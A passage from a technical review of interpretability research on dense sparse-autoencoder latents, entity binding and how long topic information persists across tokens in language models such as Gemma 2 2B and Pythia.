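The judge was unclear in 2.4% to 5.1% of cases with examples from the same text, and in 53.1% to 79.8% with examples from other texts. This is good evidence that 7541 does not stand for a simple fixed topic. If it stood for health, for example, the judge could easily have matched phrases about health from other texts with a completion about health.

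This is much weaker evidence against a fixed abstract meaning. A judge comparing a completion about a casino with phrases about podcasts and tax returns will probably find the answer unclear for many kinds of latent. Running the same comparison on dense latents with a known abstract meaning, such as those that track position in a sentence, would show how often the judge finds the answer unclear when the meaning is fixed.

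Sun and colleagues report how often the judge's verdict was unclear, but not how often its clear verdicts matched the direction of steering. For the pair 12613 and 7655, the judge still reached a clear verdict in about 47% of cases with examples from other texts. If those verdicts usually matched the direction of steering, the pair would have to mean something similar in different texts. If they matched only half the time, that would favour the register explanation.

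They also gave Gemini five phrases on which latent 7541 was active and asked it to explain what the latent responds to. When the phrases came from a single text, the explanations were often narrow, such as the band Greta Van Fleet, the *Beautiful Creatures* books, or trauma in children. The explanations became vague when the phrases came from different texts. Seven of the ten published explanations for these mixed phrases contain the word "specific", and four of those seven describe references to particular named or identifiable things.

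That could be a real clue that 7541 is active wherever a text names a particular item from a broader category, such as one martial art or one medical condition. But a language model might also answer "a reference to something specific" when asked what any five unrelated phrases have in common. Asking for explanations of five randomly chosen phrases would help settle this. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation of any latent may overfit a single text, so they expected part of the drop in specificity.

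### A register or a fixed property?

If the direction is a register, the model assigns it to a concept separately in each text. The same paragraph about casinos could then activate latent 7541 in one text and latent 2009 in another, depending on what else the text contains. If the direction has a fixed meaning, the paragraph's content determines which latent is active, and casino facts and healthcare must have something in common.

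A register along a single direction holds only one number, the projection onto that direction, which is too little to specify reliably which of thousands of topics is current. At most it could hold a label, such as "first topic" or "second topic". The model would have to get the topic itself from other directions, or from earlier tokens that have the same label.

A fixed meaning, however, may be a property that no one has a word for. Suppose a model places topics on a two-dimensional map, with casinos at $(2, 1)$, business sales at $(-1, 2)$, healthcare at $(1, -2)$ and press conferences at $(-2, -1)$. One pair of dense latents covers the horizontal axis. The first is active on casinos and healthcare, and the second on business sales and press conferences, although neither group has an obvious theme.

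Steering along this fixed axis would still bring back a different topic in each text. The casino text has moved on to the sale, so the model is at $(-1, 2)$. Removing the horizontal component gives $(0, 2)$, and adding twice the earlier activation of 2 gives $(4, 2)$, which is closest to casinos of the four topics. The other text has moved on to the press conference, at $(-2, -1)$. Removing the horizontal component gives $(0, -1)$, and adding twice the earlier activation of 1 gives $(2, -1)$, which is closest to healthcare. The topics differ because the two texts have different vertical components, which steering doesn't change.

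Sun and colleagues take the return of text-specific concepts as support for the register, though they grant that a general property is difficult to rule out. The map suggests that this result doesn't favour either reading, because an arbitrary but fixed axis through a space of topics would also explain why judges find examples from other texts unhelpful and why explanations across texts are vague.

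The map also fits the finding that individual dense latents change with the SAE's training seed while their subspace stays largely the same. If 7541 and 2009 are an arbitrary line through a stable space of topics, an SAE trained with another seed would find a different line, and its pair would separate different topics. If the model instead has a register on one particular line, one might expect SAEs to find that line repeatedly. This argument isn't decisive because an SAE could mix a real register with other dense features. It would be worth repeating the steering test with pairs from several seeds.

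A dense latent could also have a simpler fixed meaning. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes some dense latents that are active on numeric data and others that are active on topic sentences. A latent for numbers would stay active through a passage of financial results in one text and a list of sunrise times in another, which an observer could easily take for two unrelated topics. In the published examples, latents 7541 and 15275 seem to be active on a text's subject matter, such as healthcare or mental health, while their partners are active on the event or medium around it, such as a press conference or a podcast. This reading is a guess from a few short labels, and the third pair doesn't fit it well.

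The clearest test would be to put the same paragraph into many different texts and record which latent of the pair is active on it. If each latent has a fixed meaning, the same one should be active nearly every time, whereas if the pair acts as a register, the active latent should depend on the surrounding text. A related test would be to train a classifier to predict the active latent from isolated paragraphs, then evaluate it on paragraphs from new texts. Accuracy well above chance would be evidence for a fixed meaning.

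The model's output depends only on its input, so it must also have some rule for assigning a register. The rule might assign the first topic in a text to one side and the next topic to the other. Being the first topic in a text is itself a general property, so the two readings overlap. But under such a rule, reversing the order of two sections should swap which latents are active, which a fixed map would not predict.

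The steering and judging results rule out meanings that are both fixed and easy to recognise, but they don't otherwise show whether the directions have fixed meanings or meanings the model assigns. Fixed meanings seem somewhat more likely, because they explain the same results without requiring the model to assign anything.

### Evidence from later work

No one seems to have replicated the steering test in another model since the paper came out in June 2025. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Sun and colleagues estimate that all their SAE training and text generation would take about 30 hours on an A6000, a workstation graphics card, and that the judging cost less than $20.

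The closest follow-up, *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues), studies the same layer of the same model, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It adds a small linear component alongside the SAE. This component can reconstruct anything within 24 dimensions with no sparsity requirement, and the SAE reconstructs the rest. Adding the component reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%.

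Deng and colleagues then tested how well topics could be classified on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Removing the 24-dimensional component reduced accuracy from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 sparse latents aligned with topics barely changed it. This appears to be strong evidence that the dense part of the residual stream carries topics.

The classifier's success across many questions also counts against the register reading, if the latents that the component replaces include pairs such as 7541 and 2009. The classifier needs a code that stays the same from one question to the next, so it could not use a direction that the model reassigns in each text. A fixed map of topics in 24 dimensions would work well, even if no single axis had a recognisable meaning.

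However, the removal may be too destructive to support a firm conclusion. It multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5, and a classifier could fail just because its inputs no longer resembled normal ones. Removing the top 24 principal components, which point in nearly the same directions, multiplied the loss by only 2.8, so the damage depends heavily on small differences in what is removed. A less destructive test would replace the component with the one from a question on another subject and check whether the classifier then predicts that subject.

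The component consists mainly of top principal components and outlier dimensions, so it is large as well as dense. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that most dense latents lie largely outside the top five principal components. Both results could be right if most dense latents lie among the other 19 dimensions.

Outside Gemma, there is evidence for two-sided directions but not for context binding. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used latents that can take either sign. Of the 64 latents with the largest activations at a middle attention block of Pythia-1B, 12 had positive and negative peaks within a factor of three of each other. The paper warns that its examples are selected and aren't evidence that such latents generally encode opposed concepts.

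Research on how models track entities gives only indirect support to the idea that these directions act as a register for the current topic or entity. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), models processed a text about changes to the contents of boxes. They worked out the contents of the relevant box at the end, rather than building up a record of all the boxes from token to token. This weakens the assumption that models keep running records by default. However, a text's topic is relevant to almost every prediction, so keeping it available is more useful than keeping track of a box that may never come up again.

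*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that the information used to retrieve a matching entity accumulates at the last token in layers 16 to 18 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. These layers are later than those of nine of the eleven pairs in the table of unclear rates. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) trained classifiers on labelled examples, without selecting for density, and found separate sets of directions in Qwen3-32B for the traits of the current entity and those of the previous one. Each direction keeps its meaning, such as "the current entity is brave", whichever entity the text is describing. A model can therefore track the current entity without any direction whose meaning changes from text to text.

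## How does information about an entity reach later tokens?

Information about an entity mostly stays at the tokens that name it, and attention heads retrieve it when a later prediction depends on it. This is well supported for facts about a single subject and for short texts that link several people to places or things. Topic information seems to reach later tokens differently, because some heads bring it to nearly every token of a passage. Most of these studies measured neither the density nor the magnitude of the directions involved, so they are weak evidence on whether dense or large directions carry this information.

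Whether a model copies information forward or looks it up later affects what a search for persistent directions can find. Suppose a text names a company and asks twenty tokens later who owns it. If the model copied the company's details into each of the twenty residual vectors, their projection onto some direction would stay high over the whole stretch. If an attention head retrieves the details only at the last token, no projection has to stay high in between, and a search for persistent directions would find nothing even though the model uses the information.

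### One fact, step by step

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", for which the right next word is "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, ownership is the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models that are now old, the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their account has three steps:

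1. Early feed-forward blocks add details about the subject to the residual vector of its last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute from the subject's vector and add it to the last token's vector.

To test for enrichment, they converted the vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores, as the alphabet test does for decoder columns, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback".

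The rate at this token rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Averaging the subject's token embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2, so the layers must supply most of the associated words. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks at this token, the rate at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

To find the order of the other two steps, they blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens. Across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J, they set the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to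 reach the last token before the information about the subject does, and this held for prompts with different word orders.

Attention often carries the attribute itself from the subject to the last token. In GPT-2, the output of at least one attention block at the last token had the model's eventual answer as its top word in 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens reduced the figure for attention to 30.2%. The attribute ranked around 1,000th in the vocabulary on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads select it over many more prominent candidates. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights already link the subject to the attribute.

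In this account, the subject's details stay at its last token until a head retrieves one of them. The blocking experiments support this well, but other routes could explain the 30.2% that survived. A token in between might have copied the information, for example if "owned" attends to "Beats Music" and the last token attends to "owned". The relation alone may also be enough to guess a popular answer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that blocking some layers doesn't stop information from passing in earlier ones, and that reading vectors through the vocabulary is approximate, especially in early layers.

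The attributes-rate experiments used whole vectors and did not measure the density or magnitude of particular directions. A high attributes rate shows which words a vector promotes, but the directions that promote those words could account for only a small part of the vector's length.

### Gradual build-up or late extraction?

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the set of heads, feed-forward blocks and connections that a model needs for a given kind of fact. They zeroed each connection in turn and kept it only if removing it lowered the log probability of the right answer by more than a threshold. In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, the circuits contained less than 10% of the model's connections. On the facts used to build them, the circuits ranked the right answer in the top ten 73% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the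 full model. On held-out facts, random circuits of the same size never ranked the right answer in the top ten.

For the prompt "The official language of France is", the circuit works roughly as follows. In layer 14, one head attends to "language" and outputs words related to languages, while another attends to "France" and outputs something that already contains "French". The feed-forward block in layer 17 combines these outputs, making "French" the top candidate, and heads in layers 18 and 20 then strengthen it. Yao and colleagues use "relation head" for a head that attends to the relation and "mover head" for one that attends to the subject. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) also describes mixture heads, which attend to both.

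Earlier work suggested that a mover head copies the name "France" to the last token, where a feed-forward block converts it to "French". Yao and colleagues argue against this for their example, because "France" has almost no probability at the last token in any of these layers, so the head seems to copy the fact rather than the name.

They disagree with Geva and colleagues about timing. The rank of the right answer at the last token improved gradually through the early and middle layers, whereas late extraction might suggest a sudden jump. The disagreement seems smaller than it sounds, because layers 14 to 17 of 24 are at the same relative depth as layers 28 to 34 of 48, which is within the range where Geva and colleagues found most of the heads that link subjects to attributes. One would also expect a gradual rise if information about the relation reaches the last token first. Once the last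 token's vector favours languages in general, "French" moves above most of the vocabulary together with "German" and "Arabic", before any information about France has arrived. Comparing the rank of "French" with the ranks of other languages at each layer would show how much of the early rise is specific to France.

In TinyLlama, a smaller relative of the Llama models, the rank of the answer improved sharply over a few layers, so the gradual pattern doesn't hold for every model either.

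Yao and colleagues also used ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing feed-forward weights so that the new information appears at the subject's tokens. Before one such edit, a head in layer 15 attended to the word "controller" and output "controller". After the edit, it output the new answer, "Intel". Because ROME hadn't changed the head, this supports the view that the head looks up whatever information is at the subject. Lookup can also fail when the right answer is available. With the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" built up in the earlier layers, but a mover head then extracted "Malaysian".

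The scores in this study measure how much each connection affects the answer, not how large a direction is or how often it is active.

### Does the last token hold the whole entity?

In both accounts, most of the information about a subject is at its last token. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested how much of an entity's name that token holds. They took the residual vector at the last token of a name, fed it back into the model in place of a word, and added a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name.

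Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, reproduced 64% of names exactly from the vector alone, and 93% when it could also attend to the original text. The last token therefore often lacks part of the name, and the model can retrieve the rest from the earlier tokens. The vector alone was enough for only 9% of random three-token sequences, so models seem to gather names into one vector more than they do ordinary text. A name's frequency in public training text mattered more than its length in tokens.

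Exact spelling is a strict test. Most incorrect outputs were close in meaning to the original name, so a vector that fails this test could still hold most of what the model needs to answer a question about the entity. Morand and colleagues decoded whole vectors and didn't measure which directions held the name.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found SAE latents that seem to indicate whether a model has facts about an entity to retrieve. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

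For each Gemma Scope latent, they then computed a separation score at the last token of the entity's name:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of entities of that kind on which latent $j$ is active. A latent that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. For unknown-entity latents, they reversed the subtraction. To find general latents, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types, so a latent that worked for players, films and cities but not for songs would rank low.

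In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers and peaked around layer 9 of 26. The best latent for known entities is active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men", and the best one for unknown entities is active on the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues found similar latents in Llama 3.1 8B.

They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using directions from SAEs trained on the base model. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also made it refuse to give LeBron James's birthplace. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. The model had refused to answer about Wilson Brown, but with this direction added it said he was a baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

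The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual vector. If such a vector is at right angles to the original, it makes up $4/(1+4)$, or 80%, of the squared length of the result. The effect of adding such a large vector doesn't show that the natural signal is large. Better evidence comes from changing the model's weights so that no block could write along the unknown-entity direction. The model then refused considerably less often, so it seems to rely on the signal at its natural size.

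The signal also affects how attributes are retrieved. In Gemma 2 2B, the attribute-extracting heads in layers 18 and 20 attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the entity's last token reduced this attention, even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. The signal can therefore affect how much later tokens retrieve without being copied forward to them, because it changes the key at the entity's token that they are compared with.

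The refusal experiment is less clear on this point because Ferrando and colleagues steered both the entity's last token and the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Some information about whether the model can answer reaches those later tokens. In an older model, Gemma 2B, a latent at the last token before the answer separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, so it may represent uncertainty about the whole question rather than familiarity with the entity.

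Ferrando and colleagues used density only to filter latents. They excluded any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, to make sure the rest were specific to entities. This excluded every dense latent in advance, so the fact that the latents they found are rarely active isn't evidence that dense directions lack this kind of information.

### Keeping several entities apart

When a text mentions two people, the model also has to track which facts belong to which person. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, the model has to link Bob to Thailand, not France, and it can only get this link from the text.

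Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a matching label to the two members of each pair. In their notation, the vectors for an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ in pair $k$ are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms represent the entity or attribute itself. The $b$ terms are binding vectors, which depend only on the pair's number. Alice and France get the vectors for pair 0, and Bob and Thailand get those for pair 1. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose binding vector marks the same pair as Bob's.

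If this is right, exchanging the labels should swap where the model places Alice and Bob. Feng and Steinhardt estimated $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ by averaging the difference between the second and first attributes' vectors over 500 samples from many texts, which cancels out the particular countries. They added this difference to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand, which gave France the label for pair 1 and Thailand the label for pair 0. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They ran experiments of this kind on LLaMA 30B and recorded how often the model still gave the original answer.

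| Labels exchanged | Original answer, first person | Original answer, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both countries and people | 97% | 99% |
| Countries only, with random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |
| People only, with random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |

This is strong evidence because exchanging one set of labels reversed nearly every answer and exchanging both restored them, which general damage to the model wouldn't do. The comparison with random vectors shows that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

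The labels don't depend on where the words are. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position information as if the two people, or the two countries, had traded places, its answers barely changed. The labels also carry over between tasks. With three pairs, differences estimated from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for differences from the capitals task itself and 33% for guessing. But the model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task, so binding vectors aren't universal.

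A binding vector is a label with a fixed meaning, such as "the second pair", that attaches to different things in different texts. The context-binding latents would have to be similar if they served as registers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated binding vectors only at the tokens for entities and attributes, and at the token just after each entity. They didn't measure density, and they matched random vectors to the binding vectors in length without reporting what share of the residual vector the binding vectors make up. It is unknown whether binding vectors stay active on the words between an entity and its attribute.

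### Retrieving one entity among many

Labels that let a model match two or three entities with their attributes may not work for twenty. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a subspace that mainly encodes the order of entities and attributes in a text, and found that it affects which attributes the model links to which entities. If the labels are positions in an order, nearby ones could be hard to tell apart. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, the model's answers fell to chance when two binding vectors were too close together.

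*Mixing Mechanisms* tested this on lists of up to 20 groups, using nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The main experiment moved the last token's residual vector from one prompt to another. A short example shows how the result identifies what that vector contained:

- The receiving prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves.
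- The other prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

If the transferred vector contains "the second group", the model should output "jam", which is second in the receiving prompt. If it contains "the group with Ann", the model should output "ale". If it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer in the prompt the vector came from, the model should output "pie". *Mixing Mechanisms* calls these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, respectively.

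The model used all three mechanisms. Position in the list almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Many of the other answers there came from neighbouring groups. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's output distribution with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

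The reflexive mechanism exists because attention only goes backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't answer a question about who loves tea by searching for a name marked with "tea". But the vector for "tea" can contain a pointer to Tim, which the model can use to retrieve his name.

In one variation, the right answer to the other prompt was "cod", which appears nowhere in the receiving prompt. Transferring the vector just before the layer where retrieval starts didn't make the model answer "cod", but transferring it one layer later did. Before retrieval, the last token therefore held only a pointer, which the model couldn't use to look up "cod" in a text that didn't contain it. This agrees with the 2026 study of boxes described earlier, in which models worked out a box's contents only at the end.

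*Mixing Mechanisms* measured the effect of the transferred vector, not the density or magnitude of any direction within it. The mechanisms changed in strength as the researchers added unrelated text between the groups, and the lexical mechanism weakened.

### Heads that write about the topic

Other heads deal with kinds of text rather than single facts. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, looked for heads that specialise in particular kinds of text. At each step where a model adds several vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$ to get a sum $y$, they score each vector by how close it is to the sum:

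$$p_j = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1,\; 0\right), \qquad \mathrm{importance}_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. They applied this to Llama 2 7B with 1,000 sentences from each of several kinds of text. Some heads that hardly mattered in general web text were important for code, languages other than English, or arithmetic.

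Ferrando and Voita also examined what these heads can write. A head's matrix $W_{OV}$ breaks down into pairs of directions. For each pair, the head detects one direction in the vectors it attends to and writes the other. They translated the written directions into words. In one head that is active on code, one direction promotes "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone", and another promotes "Java" and "JVM". A head that is active on other languages has a direction for "Sydney", "Queensland" and "Australian". *Head Pursuit* (2025) similarly found heads that specialise in narrow groups of words, such as names, colours or words that express sentiment.

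These lists come from the weights, so they show what a head can write but not how often it writes it. "Code" and "not English" are also broad categories, closer to types of text than to topics.

Ferrando and Voita's work is the only one in this section that measured something close to both magnitude and density, but for heads, not directions. Their importance score depends on the size of a head's contribution, but a contribution that points against the sum scores zero, however large. They also counted how often each head's contribution exceeded a threshold. A head can exceed it on most tokens while writing along a different direction each time, so a frequently active head doesn't imply a dense direction.

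*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B into many smaller units, some of which deal with more specific topics. In these units, every later token in a sentence attends back to the words that signal the topic. One unit does this for words about presidency, and others for alcohol addiction, medication instructions or terms of service. The researchers found these units by inspection and hypothesize that they keep a topic available so that it can influence the choice of later words.

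The primer by Ferrando and colleagues describes a similar case from an SAE trained on the outputs of attention layers. One feature is active through almost all of a text about pets, and the attention head responsible for it attends to the pet-related words.

In these examples, the model looks up the topic again at each token from the same few keywords, so the topic signal stays raised throughout the passage. This partly removes the difference between copying and looking up. The topic's direction is persistent, but like any direction for a single topic, it needn't be dense.

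The same persistent signal could also come from a relay, in which each token copies the topic from the token before it. To test this, an experimenter could stop all tokens after the fortieth from attending to the keywords, while leaving the rest of their attention intact. If the topic signal disappeared, each of those tokens must have been getting it directly from the keywords, and if it survived, the tokens in between must have been passing it on.

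## How long does topic information last across tokens?

A signal specific to the current document lasts for at least 512 tokens in the middle layers of the two models researchers have tested most directly, though more than half of it fades within the first 16 tokens. Part of this signal is the document's topic, and part is probably its genre and style. It is unclear how much of it the models carry forward and how much they recompute as the text returns to the same subject. No one has reported how dense or large the longest-lasting individual directions are.

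### Natural documents and shuffled sentences

The persistence measure of Luo and colleagues takes the rise in a latent's projection that remains after $\tau$ tokens and divides it by the initial rise. Suppose the projection averages 2 over all tokens and 10 on tokens where the latent is active. If it averages 5 sixteen tokens after an activation, then

$$R_j(16) = \frac{5-2}{10-2} = 0.375,$$

so just over a third of the rise is left.

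Luo and colleagues computed this at lags from 1 to 512 tokens, for two kinds of standard SAE trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The texts came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. The control texts joined whole sentences from different documents, so they lacked only what sentences from the same document share.

In natural documents, the median persistence was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, while in the control texts it had fallen to about zero well before that. Luo and colleagues modeled persistence $R$ at a lag of $\tau$ tokens as $R \propto \tau^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ about 0.32 for natural documents and about 0.9 for the control. The fitted curve for natural documents falls to 41% of its one-token value after 16 tokens and 14% after 512, compared with 8% and 0.4% for the control.

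This is good evidence that the lasting signal depends on the document, but text within a document shares more than a topic. A court ruling has a consistent formal style, and a Python file is written in one programming language, so latents for these properties would also persist in natural documents and fade in the control. A control that joined sentences from different documents of one genre, such as encyclopedia articles, would better isolate the topic.

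We also can't learn much about entities from these results, because Luo and colleagues left out latents that were active fewer than 256 times. That probably excluded most latents for particular people or companies.

A projection can stay high because the model carries information from earlier tokens or because the text keeps supplying it, as an article about shipping does by repeatedly mentioning ships. Shuffling removes both effects, so it can't separate them. A better test would put the same neutral passage after two openings on different subjects. Any difference between the projections in that passage would then have to come from the openings.

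Luo and colleagues also tried adding a weighted copy of the latents' activations from an earlier token to the SAE's reconstruction of each token. In Pythia-160M, this removed 0.89% of one SAE's error when the activations came from the previous token and 0.22% when they came from 32 tokens earlier. In Gemma 2 2B, the reduction was about 0.40% at a distance of one token and 0.02% at 16. Activations from the shuffled texts didn't help. The gains are probably small because each token's own vector already contains most of the relevant context, and the SAE has reconstructed much of it.

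### Temporal SAEs

A standard SAE encodes each token separately, and its training doesn't encourage a latent to stay active from one token to the next. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They assigned 20% of the latents to a high-level group and trained that group to reconstruct the residual vector as well as it could on its own. The other 80% help reconstruct what that group misses.

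A further term in the objective applies only to the high-level group. Let $z_t$ be the list of that group's activations at token $t$, and $s$ the cosine similarity between two such lists. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, training reduces

$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(s(z_t, z_{t-1})\right)}{\sum_{k} \exp\left(s(z_t, z_{t-1}^{(k)})\right)},$$

where the sum runs over all the pairs in the training batch, most of which come from other texts. (The full objective adds a mirrored version.) To score well, the activations have to be similar for neighbouring tokens and different between texts. Without the second requirement, the latents could satisfy the objective by having the same values everywhere.

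In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained on these latents were better at identifying the subject of an MMLU question, and which question a token came from, than classifiers trained on standard SAE latents. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the comparison between texts with a plain penalty on change, accuracy in Pythia-160M fell by 7 points for subjects and 10 points for questions. When they instead paired each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens earlier, accuracy rose by 11 points for questions but fell by 2 points for subjects. A longer window therefore seems to make the latents carry more about the particular text and less about its general subject.

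They also joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text, and plotted the eight most active latents. Most changes in activity occurred where the passages joined, but some latents stayed active in later, unrelated passages. The model seems to have carried this information forward, since nothing in the later passages explains the activity, but the evidence comes from a single text.

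The high-level latents don't reliably change more slowly across tokens than the others. Bhalla and colleagues measured how sharply activations jump between neighbouring tokens, with lower scores for smoother latents. In Pythia-160M, their high-level latents scored 0.09 and the others 0.17. When Luo and colleagues trained their own version on the same layer, the high-level latents scored higher, at 0.18 against 0.11. In Gemma 2 2B, both teams got 0.10 for the high-level latents and 0.15 for the others, but Luo and colleagues found no clear difference in persistence between the groups. Similarity between neighbouring tokens is evidently weak evidence that a latent will persist over hundreds of tokens.

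### Temporal feature analysis

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that the previous 500 residual vectors of a text can together account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Chance would explain only part of this. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, 500 vectors would capture about 22% of a random vector's squared length.

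Their method, temporal feature analysis, splits each residual vector into two parts:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}.$$

An attention module computes the predictable part, $x_{p,t}$, by combining information from earlier tokens. A sparse autoencoder then encodes the remainder, $x_{n,t}$, as new information. The module uses the current token to select earlier tokens, so "predictable" is slightly misleading, and $x_{p,t}$ is closer to the part of the current vector that resembles its context.

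Lubana and colleagues tested whether the predictable part also changes slowly by separating the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 with the slow half, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs. In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, the predictable parts of tokens were similar within an event but not across events. In chat transcripts, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly with position. The slowly changing content of the residual stream therefore includes the current event, the speaker and the position in the text, as well as the topic.

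The predictable part made up most of the reconstruction's length at about half the model's depth, but not at layer 26 of a Llama model, about 81% of the way through. Lubana and colleagues suggest that later layers discard context that doesn't help predict the next word. That would fit with context-binding latents being concentrated in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. But in Llama models, the sparse part often came to dominate the reconstruction during training, and the researchers had to change the type of SAE to prevent this, so the difference may partly be due to unstable training.

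### Persistent SAEs and their decay rates

Both of these methods fix in advance which part of the SAE should hold slow information. Luo and colleagues instead give each latent its own decay rate, $\lambda_j$, and let training choose it. Their Persistent SAE first computes a sparse activation $a_j(t)$ from the current token, as a standard SAE does. It then mixes this into a running state:

$$h_j(t) = \lambda_j\, h_j(t-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(t).$$

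The decoder reconstructs the residual vector from the states rather than the activations. If a latent with a rate of 0.9 has an activation of 10 on one token and 0 afterwards, its state rises to 1 and then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The half-life is the number of tokens after which half of the state is left:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln (1/2)}{\ln \lambda_j}.$$

| Decay rate | Half-life in tokens | Where it occurs |
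|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.3 | Median latent, Pythia-160M |
| 0.338 | 0.6 | Median latent, Pythia-12B |
| 0.622 | 1.5 | 95th percentile, Pythia-12B |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | |
| 0.918 | 8.1 | Slowest published example, Gemma 2 2B |
| 0.99 | 69 | |
| 0.999 | 693 | Upper limit set by the method |

The learned rates are surprisingly low. The slowest-decaying latent that Luo and colleagues describe, one for cosmology, has a half-life of eight tokens, and most latents lose over half of their state by the next token. Lengthening the training passages from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median rate in Pythia-160M only from 0.122 to 0.151.

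These half-lives are consistent with persistence over hundreds of tokens, because a decay rate doesn't measure how long the model keeps a signal. Suppose a topic latent has an activation of 5 on every token of a passage. Its state settles at 5 at any rate, and a high rate only delays its rise and fall. Training should therefore favor low rates for perfectly steady signals, and high rates for latents that flicker while the underlying signal stays steady. The smoothness scores, where lower is smoother, support this. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations of the slowest 1% of latents scored 0.26, compared with 0.14 for a standard SAE, while their states scored 0.03.

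The decay rates still contain some information about persistence. When Luo and colleagues sorted the latents into five groups by decay rate, the groups with higher rates had higher median persistence at each lag.

The next table gives the reconstruction scores for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a standard SAE that keeps the strongest activations in each batch, and a Matryoshka SAE also requires a small subset of its latents to reconstruct the vector without the rest. Every SAE has 16,384 latents.

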